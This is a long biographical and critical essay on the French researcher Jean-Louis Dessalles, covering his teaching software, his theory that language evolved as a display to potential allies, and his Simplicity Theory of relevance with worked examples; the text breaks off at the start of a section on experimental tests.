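# Jean-Louis Dessalles: his career, his research on language and relevance, and his view of artificial intelligence

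## Education, career and teaching at Télécom Paris

Jean-Louis Dessalles (born 1956) is a French researcher in artificial intelligence and cognitive science. He has spent his career at Télécom Paris, an engineering school, and has mostly studied what people say in ordinary conversation and why they say it. He developed two theories from this work. The first is that humans evolved language to display their worth to potential allies. The second, Simplicity Theory, is a formal account of what people find interesting enough to mention. Readers outside linguistics may know him for *Des intelligences TRÈS artificielles* (2019), a book about what current AI lacks.

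The origin of language is an unusual subject for an engineer at a telecommunications school. In an interview around 2017 for *The fundamentals of language*, a profile from the Institut Mines-Télécom (IMT), the group to which the school belongs, Dessalles said he had chosen "a subject relevant to the resources I had available to me", meaning computers. In practice, this meant treating conversation as something a program should be able to reproduce. A computer running a good theory of conversation should produce remarks that a person would find sensible.

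### Degrees and posts

According to Télécom Paris, Dessalles entered the École Polytechnique, one of the most selective French engineering schools, in 1976 and graduated from Télécom Paris in 1981. The school was then called the École Nationale Supérieure des Télécommunications (ENST) and later Télécom ParisTech, so his older papers carry those names. Ghiskier and Moulai (2020) write in *Des intelligences TRES artificielles, Jean-Louis Dessalles, Odile Jacob, 2019*, a review of his book on AI, that he has taught and done research at the school since 1981. He received his doctorate in 1993, after twelve years on the staff. In 2008 he obtained the habilitation, the French qualification to supervise research, at the Université Paris-Sorbonne.

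English texts give him different titles. In 1996 he called himself an assistant professor; the school later used "associate professor", and I'MTech's *Jean-Louis Dessalles*, a short author note, uses "senior lecturer", probably for the same French grade. These titles are now out of date. Télécom Paris (2024) marked him as emeritus on its December 2024 faculty chart, and Télécom Paris' *Data Intelligence Graphs*, a page with school news up to October 2026, lists him as professor emeritus in the team of that name (DIG). The team works on data science, machine learning and AI within the school's LTCI laboratory. So he had left his regular post by the end of 2024 and keeps his affiliation, although his individual profile on the school's site still showed the old rank some months later.

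### SAVANT and the 1993 thesis

Dessalles's early work was about teaching. In 1984 he published two papers on SAVANT, a program that taught ENST's engineering students over a telecommunications link, and he presented it as a "third way" for computer assistance in higher education. By 1990 he was writing about a third version, SAVANT3, which was meant to teach concepts. Practice trains students to carry out a calculation, but any amount of it may not correct a mistaken idea of what the calculation is about, and the mistake may cause no trouble until somebody draws out its consequences.

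Many designers of teaching software at the time were trying to build an automatic tutor. In *Modèles Informatiques du Langage et de la Cognition*, a description of his research, Dessalles (1996) considered several roles a computer might play for a learner (laboratory, multimedia database, teacher, colleague) and chose another, the critic. SAVANT3 intervened when its exchange with the student reached an inconsistent or undesirable situation, and then argued with the student about it. The title of a 1993 paper summarizes the approach as "learning with an intelligent critic, not with a tutor".

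A critic is useful only if its objections are relevant, so the program needed a rule for relevance. Dessalles called his rule the Problematic Theory of Conversation. Under this theory, every utterance must either establish or reduce a problem, which can be an inconsistency, an improbability or something undesirable. Suppose a person waiting for a bus remarks that the shelter is made of metal. The others will wait for the speaker to go on, or ask what the point is. If the speaker adds that a thunderstorm is coming, the remark becomes a good contribution because it now bears on something undesirable. Dessalles also predicted, in a claim that can be tested, that an utterance that neither establishes nor reduces a problem will cause a severe breakdown in the conversation.

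He tested the theory by building a second program, PARADISE-2. It could reconstruct a real conversation from the principles of the theory and a purely declarative knowledge base, which held facts and rules but no instructions about what to say when. This is a stronger result than a description after the fact, because the program had to generate the remarks. It is still limited, because a researcher who writes the knowledge base knows which conversation the program should produce, and one reconstructed conversation doesn't show how well the method would work on conversations nobody had prepared it for.

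Dessalles's 1993 doctoral thesis, *Modèle cognitif de la communication spontanée, appliqué à l'apprentissage des concepts* ("A cognitive model of spontaneous communication, applied to the learning of concepts"), combined his work on teaching and conversation. Afterwards he gradually dropped the teaching application and continued to study conversation. He told IMT that when he finished the thesis he had hoped to work out why we talk and what we talk about within a few months. Nearly 24 years later he was still working on both questions and had analysed tens of hours of recorded talk. His later work divided the three kinds of problem in his early theory between Simplicity Theory, which covers improbability, and a separate model of argument, which covers conflicts between beliefs or desires.

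### Genetic algorithms and emergence

Even when a machine can make relevant remarks, one may ask what purpose they serve. By 1996, Dessalles had seen a paradox in this question. If human communication were simply a cooperative exchange of information, it would not survive natural selection. Individuals who listened but kept their knowledge to themselves would do better than those who shared it, and talking should have died out.

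Dessalles used genetic algorithms to look for a way round the paradox. Such a program holds a population of candidate solutions, each coded as a string of symbols. It scores them, copies the better ones more often, recombines the copies, changes a few symbols at random, and repeats the cycle for many generations. Engineers mostly use the technique to find good designs, but Dessalles used it as a model of evolution, to find out under which conditions human-like communication could appear and then last. He had been publishing on the technique since 1992, and his first book, *L'ordinateur génétique* (1996), came out of the same interest. Simulations like these can show that an explanation is consistent, in that selfish agents do end up talking given certain benefits and drawbacks. They cannot show whether our ancestors faced those benefits and drawbacks.

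In the same years he wrote a group of papers on emergence with Eric Bonabeau, who later became known for work on swarm intelligence. Emergence is the appearance, in a system of many parts, of a pattern that no single part contains, as when ants that react only to their immediate surroundings form a trail. Two papers from 1995, written with Alain Grumbach as well, reviewed the idea critically and then proposed a conceptual framework for it. Bonabeau and Dessalles wrote the third, "Detection and emergence" (1997), on their own. As its title suggests, their approach was distinctive in its attention to an observer who detects the pattern. Dessalles returned to the subject in 2005 with Denis Phan, in a paper whose title mentioned "complexity reduction" as well as "detection". An observer who notices the trail has less to describe than one who must list the position of every ant. This kind of drop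 in complexity is also the central quantity of Simplicity Theory, which connects the emergence papers to his other research.

### The 2000 conference on the evolution of language

Dessalles contributed to the international conferences on the evolution of language in Edinburgh in 1996 and London in 1998. The third was held at his own school in 2000, and he organised it, according to the Portobello Bookshop's author note. He edited the proceedings with Laleh Ghadakpour, a frequent co-author in those years, and his own paper at the conference proposed two stages in the evolution of language use. That year he also edited the proceedings of a one-day meeting of the French association for cognitive research on evolution and cognition, and published *Aux origines du langage*, which he later reissued in English as *Why We Talk*. The philosophers Edouard Machery, Jason McKenzie Alexander and Fiona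 Cowie discussed the book with him in a symposium in the journal *Biology and Philosophy* in 2010.

### Books

English titles in italics in this table are those of published translations; the rest are literal renderings.

| Year | French title | English title | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | *L'ordinateur génétique* | "The genetic computer" | Computing with genetic algorithms |
| 2000 | *Aux origines du langage* | *Why We Talk* (2007, second edition 2009) | Why natural selection favoured talking |
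| 2006 | *Les origines du langage*, with Pascal Picq and Bernard Victorri | "The origins of language" | A joint book; Dessalles's part is on the ethology of language, that is, language as a natural behaviour |
| 2008 | *La pertinence et ses origines cognitives* | "Relevance and its cognitive origins" | What makes a remark worth saying |
| 2016 | *Le fil de la vie*, with Cédric Gaucherel and Pierre-Henri Gouyon | *Information, the Hidden Side of Life* (2019) | Information as what lasts in living things |
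| 2019 | *Des intelligences TRÈS artificielles* | "VERY artificial intelligences" | What current AI lacks |

Ghiskier and Moulai call the last of these his seventh book, which is correct if *Why We Talk* counts as a separate book.

Unlike the rest, *Le fil de la vie* ("The thread of life") is not mainly about conversation. It grew out of discussions between Dessalles, the ecologist Gaucherel and the evolutionary biologist Gouyon, who had each come to the same question about nature in a different way. Organisms die, so what connects them across time? In Dessalles's summary, the answer is information. The lasting living entities are immaterial, and they exist through us in genes, in culture and in ecosystems. On this view, the struggle for existence is between messages, and a plant or a person is only a message's short-lived host. Richard Dawkins had made a similar view of genes familiar in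 *The Selfish Gene* (1976), and he also extended it to culture. *Le fil de la vie* goes further by including ecosystems.

Dessalles and his co-authors also hold that life reads information as well as producing it. A stretch of DNA, for example, does nothing until a cell reads it. In this they differ from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who measured information by the improbability of a message and left its meaning aside. Dessalles presented his disagreement with Shannon's probabilistic approach in October 2016 at the Institut Henri Poincaré in Paris, during a conference for the centenary of Shannon's birth. He and his co-authors offer the book as a new description of the living world. That seems the right way to take it, because it is hard to think of an observation that would refute the claim that the message, not the organism, is what lives. Such a description should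 be judged by whether biologists find it helpful.

### Courses and co-authors

Dessalles's courses followed his research fairly closely. In November 2023, he listed two current courses in *Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Modelling* (Dessalles, 2023). "Social Emergence in Complex Systems" took up themes from his 1990s research, and "Algorithmic Information Theory and AI" covered the mathematics behind Simplicity Theory. He had stopped giving several others, including courses on logic and knowledge representation, a cognitive approach to natural language processing, and the evolution of language, the last of these for the Cogmaster, a master's programme in cognitive science in Paris.

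In 2021 Dessalles released a public counterpart to the mathematics course, "Understanding Artificial Intelligence through Algorithmic Information Theory", on the teaching platform edX. Algorithmic information theory measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a million zeros is simple because a very short program can print it, while a million random digits are complex because no program much shorter than the digits themselves can do so. Most of Dessalles's own contribution is in the part called *Subjective Information and Simplicity*, which opens with a lottery draw of consecutive numbers. People find the draw 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 almost unbelievable, even though it is exactly as likely as any other.

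The standard theory seems to make the problem worse. It assigns a high "algorithmic probability" to objects with short programs, so the simple draw should strike us as especially probable, yet it strikes us as improbable. The course uses this conflict to introduce unexpectedness as a drop in complexity, then applies the idea to coincidences, newsworthiness and beauty. It ends with a "compressionist" view of AI, in which much of intelligent processing consists of finding shorter descriptions. The course thus teaches the standard mathematics together with Dessalles's own theory, which is much less well established.

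Dessalles has done much of his work since 2000 with co-authors. He and Ghadakpour wrote about how people represent time and about contrast, the idea that we describe a thing by its difference from a prototype. He returned to contrast years later with Giovanni Sileno, Isabelle Bloch and Jamal Atif. He worked with Adrian Dimulescu on narrative interest and with Damien Munch on how French sentences express the course of events in time. Between 2012 and 2017, he and Antoine Saillenfest co-wrote several papers applying Simplicity Theory to stories, moral dilemmas and judgements of probability. With Pierre-Alexandre Murena and Antoine Cornuéjols, he used minimal description length to solve analogies, puzzles in which one word changes into another and the solver must change a third in the same way.

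Some of his later papers are closer to engineering. With Etienne Houzé and Ada Diaconescu, a colleague at the school, he used the theory to decide which events in a smart home are worth remembering and to explain what the home's system does. In 2023 he returned to the question he had worked on in the 1990s when he and Julien Lie-Panis published a model in the *Journal of Theoretical Biology* of how people's displays of commitment can become exaggerated.

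## Why humans talk: language as a display to potential allies

Talking takes a lot of time and effort. *Language: The missing selection pressure* (Dessalles, 2017; published in a journal in 2020) cites estimates that it takes up between a fifth and a third of waking life. The average person speaks about 16,000 words a day, and some reach 45,000. Speakers also need vocabularies of tens of thousands of words, and finding out something worth telling takes time and sometimes involves risk. In *Aux origines du langage* (2000) and its English edition, *Why We Talk* (2007), Dessalles tried to explain what speakers get in return.

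Dessalles presented the puzzle as a dilemma in *Human language*, a 2014 chapter. Nobody should give a competitor valuable information for nothing in return, or listen to worthless information. Most animals accordingly tell each other little that is useful about their surroundings. Bees and ants are exceptions, but they inform only their kin, and helping kin helps copies of their own genes. People talk to non-relatives, often several at once, and much of what they say has no practical use. Dessalles recorded conversations about, for example, a third-division football team that had reached the semi-finals of the national cup and which wild animals eat hot chilli peppers.

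Many linguists and biologists have called the benefits of language obvious, or even enormous. For Dessalles this makes the origin of language harder to explain, because other apes should then have evolved it too. Steady selection pressure can transform a trait within a few dozen generations, so chimpanzees are probably not still on their way to language. Their way of communicating already suits the life they lead. A theory of the origin of language therefore needs a benefit to speakers that existed only among human ancestors.

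### Why talk is not an exchange of favours

In *Why talk?* (2014), Dessalles rejects the oldest answer, that language benefits the species as a whole, because selection would favour silent listeners. A better answer is reciprocity, where I tell you something today and you tell me something tomorrow. This can work if each favour helps the receiver far more than it burdens the giver, and if people stop helping those who never return favours.

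But Dessalles argues that people in conversation do nearly the reverse of what traders would do. Traders would prize talkative companions, drop silent ones, pester experts for their knowledge and take care over whom they tell. Speakers instead compete for a hearing and hardly mind who is listening, and academics struggle to find readers. Listeners will even pay to avoid some information, such as advertising. When they do respond, they criticize more often than they thank. They also do the checking, though in a trade of favours one would expect the giver to worry about being cheated.

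This last observation is weaker evidence than it looks. Edouard Machery pointed out in the 2010 symposium on *Why We Talk* that receivers can be cheated too. Some male dance flies, for example, give females fake nuptial gifts. Listeners could therefore have reason to be suspicious even if talk were an exchange of favours. The competition to speak is harder to explain that way, since people exchanging favours don't normally compete to give first.

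Two other theories come closer to what Dessalles observes. Geoffrey Miller proposed that language evolved as a sexual display, which would explain why people compete to speak. But if so, children should talk little before puberty, the sexes should differ markedly in ability, and each should talk mainly to the other. Robin Dunbar proposed that chatting replaced grooming as a way of maintaining friendships. Dessalles objects that synchronized grunts could do this without a huge vocabulary. His own theory combines Miller's idea that language is a display with Dunbar's idea that it serves friendship.

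### What speakers gain

Dessalles's argument starts from the fact that humans, like many social primates, form political coalitions, in which allies support one another in competition with others. A bad choice of allies is harmful, so it helps to know who would make a good one. Dessalles holds that a good ally notices things early. Nobody can see this quality directly, but people show it when they talk, because they have to notice something before they can report it. Jordan (2007), reviewing the book, summed up the idea as being able to say "I saw it first" and being correct. Listeners reward such speakers with status and alliance.

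On this account, the listener learns two things from a remark: what happened, and that this speaker noticed it. Only the second has to be valuable, so people can talk about football results and chilli peppers without wasting their time. The talk is a social signal, a demanding display that attracts partners. The biologist Amotz Zahavi had already explained some apparently generous animal behaviour this way. Birds that mob a predator, for instance, may be advertising their readiness to take risks for the group. Such a display is reliable if it is more demanding for those who lack the advertised quality.

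Relevance is therefore central to the theory. In *Altruism, Status, and the Origin of Relevance* (1998), Dessalles treated it as a basic property of language and was surprised that Steven Pinker had given it and related matters only five of the 430 pages of *The Language Instinct*. By 2000, in *Language and Hominid Politics*, he was describing relevance as what makes human communication unique among animals.

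Anatomy gives the theory some support. Dessalles notes that evolution greatly changed the human organs of speech but left hearing practically unchanged, as one would expect if speakers benefited most. This counts against theories in which only listeners gain, though Miller's theory explains it equally well. The theory is weaker where it links being interesting to being useful. Dessalles has evidence that people choose friends partly for their conversation, but he offers no measurements showing that people who spot curious football results make better allies when something serious happens.

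### Protolanguage, argument and syntax

Dessalles accepts the linguist Derek Bickerton's idea of a protolanguage, an earlier form of communication with words but no syntax, which Bickerton attributed to *Homo erectus*. He thinks it served to signal noteworthy events. Each word named an object or a place, and hearers had to infer the event from words such as "lion" and "river". The events had to be close enough in time and space for hearers to check them. Children do something similar before they can speak. By twelve months they point at unexpected things just to share them, whereas apes that point usually do so to get something, such as food.

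Lying becomes easy once people talk about events that their listeners cannot check. Dessalles suggests that logical reasoning evolved at this stage, at first as a protection against lies. A listener who finds an inconsistency in a story announces it, and so displays his ability to tell a real surprise from a false one. Dessalles disagrees with those who think that argument evolved to improve people's knowledge. If that were its function, he says, people would not argue so much about inconsequential topics.

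In Dessalles's account, reasoning requires predicates, which are statements about things that one can accept or deny. Syntax evolved last, as an efficient way to express them. In his example, "The sister of the colleague you met yesterday is a chess champion", the news is that somebody is a chess champion. The other predicates, nested one inside another, identify her for the hearer. Recursion, the ability to put phrases inside phrases of the same kind, makes this nesting possible. Fossils cannot confirm the order of these stages, but Dessalles argues for it from their functions. He reasons that evolution cannot favor a trait for its future use, so each stage must have been useful in its own right, and protolanguage was not an unfinished version of language.

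### The 2010 symposium

Machery admired the book's comparison of human and animal communication but not its main hypothesis. In *Do we talk to be relevant?*, written for the symposium in *Biology and Philosophy*, he argued that the hypothesis "poorly accounts" for several important aspects of linguistic communication. He also remarked that it makes ordinary talk resemble scientific publication on a grand scale, an analogy Dessalles himself had drawn. Dessalles had already revised the theory. In his recent models, listeners no longer gave speakers status in return for relevance. Instead, people tried to befriend relevant speakers, and status meant being in demand as a friend. In 2017 he called the earlier version "a non-starter".

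Jason McKenzie Alexander tested the idea with his own simulation. Speaking relevantly reduced an agent's fitness, so he gave every agent a baseline fitness high enough to survive the loss, and agents in a coalition met mostly their own allies. Dessalles objected that a single gene controlled both how often and how intensely an agent spoke relevantly, and that an agent's quality had no effect on its chances of seeming relevant. He also objected that when average fitness was high, a mutant that did slightly better gained almost no advantage. The complaint about quality seems fair, because listeners cannot judge an agent's quality from a signal that does not depend on it. But the dispute also shows how much the result depends on the programmer's choices.

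McKenzie Alexander also questioned how far we can assume that selection makes communication optimal. In simple signalling games, evolution can settle on a code in which one signal stands for several situations, so hearers cannot fully rely on it. Dessalles accepts that selection may leave everyone worse off than they could be, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players who each follow their own interest both do badly. He claims only that language is a local optimum, meaning that no small change would benefit an individual.

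Fiona Cowie agreed with Dessalles that people often play down a surprising report, for instance by saying that such things happen all the time, even when they have no reason to suspect a lie. Vervet monkeys, by contrast, learn to ignore an individual that has repeatedly given false alarms but continue to trust the others. Cowie thought this was an important difference between humans and other animals. It fits Dessalles's theory well, since a listener who is judging the speaker should test honest reports too.

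### The 2014 model: why everyone talks

The theory has a serious problem if listeners are free to follow whomever they like, because the best speakers then attract nearly everybody and the rest have no reason to compete. Something like this happens on Twitter, where a few accounts have millions of followers and most have hardly any. But in conversation, almost everyone talks. Dessalles showed in "Optimal investment in social signals", published in *Evolution* in 2014, that the outcome depends on the kind of relationship people form.

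Individuals in the model differ in a hidden quality, and they benefit from attracting others. They can advertise this quality with a signal that is easier for higher-quality individuals to send. In the first version, relationships are one-sided, like following someone online. Low-quality individuals then stay silent, while the highest-quality individuals all send the same signal.

In *Why honor heroes?*, Dessalles (2024) worked out a simple case of this. Each of N individuals can follow at most m others and have at most k followers, where m is smaller than k, and everyone sees every signal. The population can then provide k followers each for Nm/k signallers, so if quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, only those with a quality above 1 – m/k send a signal. With m = 2 and k = 10, only the top fifth signal. If k rises to 100, only the top 2% do. At the threshold, signalling uses up the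 whole benefit of having k followers. Anyone below it would lose by signalling, and those above it already have k followers, so they gain nothing by signalling more.

In the second version, relationships are symmetrical. Friends have to spend time together, which limits how many a person can have, and both sides have to agree. Dessalles has each individual judge a potential friend by the strength of the signal multiplied by the time on offer, so a brilliant talker with no time to spare is a poor prospect. The best signallers end up with each other, the next best do the same, and so on down the ranking. Here everyone has a reason to signal, because even a poor signaller can lose a friend to someone slightly better.

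The mathematics is short. Let P(q) be the benefit of having friends of quality q, and suppose that a signal of strength s costs an individual of quality q the amount Cs/q, where C is a constant. Individuals raise their signals until a little more would cost as much as it gains them. This gives

s′(q) = q P′(q) / C,

where the primes stand for rates of change. If people have time for just one friend and the benefit is proportional to the friend's quality, P(q) = aq, then s(q) = aq²/2C. A person with twice the quality sends four times the signal. The cost comes to aq/2, so everyone spends half the benefit of friendship on advertising for it.

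This formula describes people below the top. In both versions, Dessalles found an "elite" who do not compete with each other and all signal at the same level. This level and the size of the elite depend on how accurate signals are, presumably because extra effort is wasted once others cannot tell two strong signals apart. In the symmetrical version, the signal therefore starts small, rises with quality and then levels off.

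In the model, universal signalling can be stable, meaning that if everybody signals, no individual does better by stopping. Like his simulations of the 1990s, the model does not establish whether early humans lived under these conditions. For that, Dessalles relies on what we know of living people. Hunter-gatherers choose foraging partners from day to day and camp companions from month to month, and friends in modern societies tend to resemble each other in age, education and occupation. Friends may be alike simply because similar people live and work near each other, and he says that researchers have yet to separate this effect from a search for interesting company.

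### Weapons and the interest in the unexpected

The 2017 paper compares nine explanations of language with ten facts about how people use it. Dessalles gives each explanation a plus where it predicts a fact, a minus where it predicts the opposite and a zero where it does neither. Social signalling gets eight pluses. It gets a minus for the fact that nearly everyone talks, which the symmetrical model can now explain, and a zero for the fact that people talk so much about abnormal events. Dessalles chose both the facts and the marks, so the table is more useful as a list of facts a theory must explain than as a way to rank theories.

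To fill the remaining gap, Dessalles used an idea about weapons that he had already put forward by 2010. At some point human ancestors began to use weapons that let them kill one another with little risk to themselves, for example while the victim slept. Even the strongest individual was then in danger from the weakest. Unlike the threat from predators, which other primates also fear, this danger came from inside the group. In *The role of the human political singularity in the emergence of language* (2014), Dessalles concludes that information replaced muscle as the main criterion for choosing friends. The best friends noticed early when something was wrong and were around often enough to give a warning. People therefore took every chance to show that they noticed odd things, however trivial. Sharing emotions also helped, because a person whose reactions are predictable seems less dangerous.

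This would explain why only humans have language, which most rival theories do not explain. But the historical evidence is thin. Dessalles cites research showing that humans are less aggressive than apes but kill each other at a similar rate, often within the group and with a single killer. That supports the claim that companions are dangerous, but not that this danger led to language. He also says the date of the change is unknown, although some researchers suspect it was early. Without a date, nobody can check whether weapons came before language.

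Some parts of the theory are easier to test. Dessalles found that spontaneous conversation in Japanese dealt with the abnormal as much as conversation in French did, which suggests that the habit is not limited to one culture. He also proposed studying how societies reacted when poison made anonymous killing possible, and how people change their circle of friends when the law no longer protects them. Results that supported him would show that insecurity makes people value alert friends, as his account of prehistory requires.

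### Outrage and praise

In the one-sided model, people of low quality do not signal. Yet some groups get every member to join in a demanding display, such as a painful initiation or a show of loyalty in wartime. When everyone takes part, people can no longer use the display to tell who is committed, so under the usual theory it should die out. In *Runaway signals* (2023), Lie-Panis and Dessalles explain its survival by outrage. For example, a person who loudly condemns someone for breaking a fast also signals that he is fasting himself.

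In their model, people who have sent the signal can pay a cost c₂ to express outrage. This raises the probability that others notice their own signal from p₁ to p₂, and it does harm h to the target. Those who have not sent the signal are the preferred targets. If everyone has sent it, the outraged pick on people whose signal they happened not to see. A display by the whole population is then stable when

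c₂ < (p₂ – p₁)h / (1 – p₂).

People must lose little by displaying outrage compared with the protection it gives them against the outrage of others. The harm from others' outrage need not be large. In one of the paper's examples, where a follower is worth 1, only part of the population takes part in the display when the harm is 0.01, but everyone does when it is 0.1.

Once everybody takes part, the most committed no longer stand out, so they have a reason to invent a more demanding display and condemn those who stay at the old level. Lie-Panis and Dessalles simulated this with four levels of signal. When both the harm and the value of a follower were high enough, the agents climbed step by step to the top level. The two researchers expect real escalation to stop when the next step becomes too demanding. They call their result a proof of concept. It assumes that outrage is honest, since agents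 who have not sent the signal cannot express it. Real hypocrites can, and the model does not explain what restrains them or why the demands of many customs stay moderate for generations.

Dessalles argues that people praise a hero mainly to show their listeners their own values, and that the hero's fame is a side effect. In his model, this splits the population into people who send no signal, people who send an ordinary one and praise heroes, and a very small number who compete for the praise with extreme acts. Praise was most worthwhile when others were unlikely to see an agent's own good deeds, and agents in the simulation were more inclined to invest in it when that chance was below about one in five.

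## What makes something worth saying: relevance and Simplicity Theory

Dessalles argues that relevant talk earns allies. If so, speakers need a way to tell what is relevant. In *La pertinence et ses origines cognitives* (2008), he asked why people talk about some events but never mention most of them. He answered that an event interests people when it is simpler to describe than to bring about. He first called this idea Complexity Drop Theory and later Simplicity Theory.

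Dessalles distinguishes two kinds of relevance. Narrative relevance makes an event worth reporting, while argumentative relevance makes a remark fit a discussion. In *Algorithmic Simplicity and Relevance* (2011), he writes that stories and discussions together take up more than 90% of conversational time. In 17 hours of family recordings, 74% of the conversation he could make out was argument and 19% was narrative, according to *A computational model of argumentation in everyday conversation*, AcaWiki's summary of one of his 2008 papers. These shares are rough because the paper did not define the categories.

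### Sperber and Wilson, and Shannon

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson proposed the best-known theory of relevance. They consider a remark relevant if it has a large effect on what the hearer thinks, for instance by leading to new conclusions, and takes little mental effort to process. Dessalles credits them with treating relevance as the result of a mental computation, but complains that they do not explain how the computation works.

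He also doubts that news is interesting because of the new conclusions it supports. In 2015 he noticed that his next-door neighbour owned an electric car and told his family, who found this well worth hearing. Dessalles (2008) points out in *Relevant situations are unexpected*, a web page he later updated, that almost nothing followed from the news. The neighbour might have had green sympathies, but so did about a quarter of the town. The news was interesting because electric cars were rare and this one was next door. The same car two blocks away would have been less interesting. The example is good, but Sperber and Wilson mainly wanted to explain how hearers work out what a speaker means, while Dessalles wants to explain why the speaker chose that topic.

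Shannon's measure of information has a different problem as an explanation of interest. A message with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, where one bit is the information in the flip of a fair coin. Pure noise is as informative as a signal can be by this measure, because nothing in it is predictable, yet people find it boring. Improbability alone therefore cannot explain interest, although the measure does what Shannon meant it to do, which is to quantify what a channel has to transmit.

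### Generation and description

Simplicity Theory replaces probability with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. For an object s and programs p that run on a machine M,

C(s) = min { length of p : M(p) = s }.

The result depends on the machine. Dessalles makes use of this dependence, which can seem a defect of the measure, by taking the observer as the machine. *Simplicity Bias in Human-generated Data* (Dessalles and Sileno, 2024) gives the example of the digits 7, 1, 9, 1, 2, 0, 2, 8. They look random, but if they are your phone number, you need only a short pointer to find them in memory.

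Description complexity, C, is then the length of the shortest description, available to the observer, that singles the situation out. On his website *Simplicity Theory* (Dessalles, 2008), which he still updates, he warns beginners against thinking of a window as simple. The word "window" is short, but picking out one particular window takes a lot of information because it looks like all the others. He uses the same point to answer the objection that simple things are boring, since ordinary things are not simple in his sense.

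One can sometimes estimate C from a thing's place in a list. In 2011 Dessalles ranked ten US presidents by the number of web pages that mentioned them. Barack Obama came first, so identifying him takes no bits once the list is given. The next two presidents take one bit each, and the four after them take two each.

Generation complexity, Cw, is the minimum information needed to set everything that must be set in the world, as the observer sees it, for a situation to occur. If somebody reaches you by chance after passing five junctions with three ways to go at each, Cw is 5 × log₂3, or about 7.9 bits. When there are no alternatives to count, Cw is the length of the simplest causal story the observer can think of, which would be long for a film star appearing in your kitchen.

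Unexpectedness is the difference between the two:

U = Cw – C.

A situation is relevant when U is greater than zero.

### The lottery in bits

In a lottery with 49 numbers, each choice of a number takes log₂49, or about 5.6 bits. Six free choices take about 33.7 bits, so every draw has the same Cw. Most people can describe a draw such as 17-19-24-35-38-43 only by listing its numbers, so C is also about 33.7 bits and U is close to zero. In *Emotion in Good Luck and Bad Luck*, Dessalles (2010) considers the draw 22-23-24-25-26-27, which can be described by the number 22 and the idea "consecutive". That saves five of the six choices, so U is about 28 bits minus the bits needed to specify the idea.

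This calculation ignores that in a real lottery the order doesn't matter and no number can come up twice. Allowing for both leaves about 14 million possible draws (23.7 bits), and 44 of those draws are runs of six. U is then at most about 18 bits. The run still stands out, but the exact figure depends on how one models the lottery.

Dessalles converts unexpectedness into a subjective probability with the formula

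p = 2^–U.

For 18 bits, p is about 1 in 318,000, which is also the ordinary probability that a draw will be a run of some kind. So in this case the formula measures how rarely a draw fits such a short description. For noise, Cw and C are equal, so U is zero and p is 1, which is why nobody remarks on it.

U can also be negative. Dessalles imagines a 40-year-old woman who died last week in a distant place. Cw is about 11 bits, the information needed to specify the week of her death among all the weeks of 40 years. Singling her out among seven billion people takes 33 bits, which is C, so U is –22 and a stranger has no reason to mention her death. If she had been a neighbour or a celebrity, C would have been far smaller.

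Dessalles applies the formula to stories detail by detail. In one example, taken from the linguist Neal Norrick, a student recalls drawing a nude model in class two weeks ago, then running into the same model, dressed, in a restaurant "just last week". The dates lower C because recent events are easy to locate in time. The nudity also lowers C, because few people have posed naked in front of the speaker. She mentions that this was a Midwest college, where one would not expect nude models, and that she met the model in Chicago, which has many other places to eat. Both details raise Cw. Dessalles conjectures that every descriptive detail in a spontaneous story increases unexpectedness. This is a bold claim, since it rests on stories whose details he interpreted afterwards.

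### Emotion

Losing ten euros and losing a friend may be equally unexpected, so interest must have a second ingredient. Dessalles writes it as

I = U + Eh,

where Eh is the emotion the event would arouse if it were not unexpected at all. The scale is logarithmic, so each extra bit of unexpectedness doubles the intensity. He has not always been so definite, and in 2011 he left open how the two quantities combine.

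Dessalles tested the idea on good and bad luck by asking 61 people, mainly engineering students, to complete nine short stories with the details that made them most emotional. The majority chose as he predicted in 19 of 21 cases. For example, in a story about a worker injured by a faulty machine, 75% set the accident the day before the planned repair rather than ten days or six weeks before.

Psychologists already knew that people feel a near miss more strongly. Dessalles added that the alternative outcome must also be simple. In another story, a mother fears that an accident victim is one of her daughter's guests, and 71% of respondents preferred the version with two invited guests to those with four or a whole class. With fewer guests, it takes less information to single out the girl in danger. The model did worse on a story in which respondents chose who finds a retired teacher unconscious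 in the woods. It predicted a colleague or a member of her bridge club, but 49% chose a retired couple.

### Relevance in an argument

A remark can also be relevant because it makes an earlier topic *less* unexpected. If somebody had told Dessalles that his neighbour worked for an electric car company, the car would have been easier to explain. In his notation, t is relevant to s in this second way if U(s | t) < U(s), meaning that knowing t makes s less unexpected.

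He illustrates this with a conversation between French students. One of them, who is about to graduate, says he will come back from Toulouse next year to take part in a rally. A friend asks whether the rally isn't only for students. Someone else says it is open to everyone, and the first student adds that people from Arcade, a company, were there. The friend agrees but points out that they were sponsors.

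In *A Cognitive Approach to Relevant Argument Generation*, Dessalles (2016) proposed a procedure that would produce such remarks through conflict detection, abduction and negation. Houzé, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2021) describe how it works in *Using Decentralized Conflict-Abduction-Negation in Policy-Making*. A person attaches a number to each proposition, positive if they wish or expect it to be true and negative if they wish or expect it to be false. There is a conflict when a proposition with a positive number is false or one with a negative number is true, and the size of the number is the conflict's strength. In the abduction step, the procedure looks for a cause and transfers the conflict to it. In the negation step, it works out what would follow if the opposite of the troublesome proposition were true. It repeats these steps until it resolves the conflict or stops without a solution.

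In the rally conversation, the student's wish to take part conflicts with the belief that only students may enter. Abduction traces the problem to the entry rule. Negation then introduces the opposite possibility, that anyone may enter, and the people from Arcade are evidence for it. The friend's last remark removes this evidence, so the conflict returns.

The students question the rule and not the graduation because some beliefs are easier to give up than others. For Dessalles, a belief is hard to give up when its opposite has a high Cw, the same quantity that makes events surprising. You can easily imagine that your bank account is overdrawn, since one forgotten expense would be enough, but it would take an extraordinary story to make you doubt that Paris is the capital of France.

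According to AcaWiki, a program that Dessalles wrote around 2008 reproduced the arguments people made in a variety of real dialogues. As with PARADISE-2 in the 1990s, someone had to supply the program with the right knowledge. Dessalles accepts this limit for the 2016 procedure, which he calls a "proof of principle", and says that its validation depends on the quality of the knowledge available.

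### Three tests

In *Understanding Narrative Interest*, Dimulescu and Dessalles (2009) gave 95 people, mostly engineers and students, 18 short stories in French, each with a gap to fill. Each story had three possible versions, which the researchers had ranked in advance by unexpectedness. Each participant saw two of them and chose the more interesting one.

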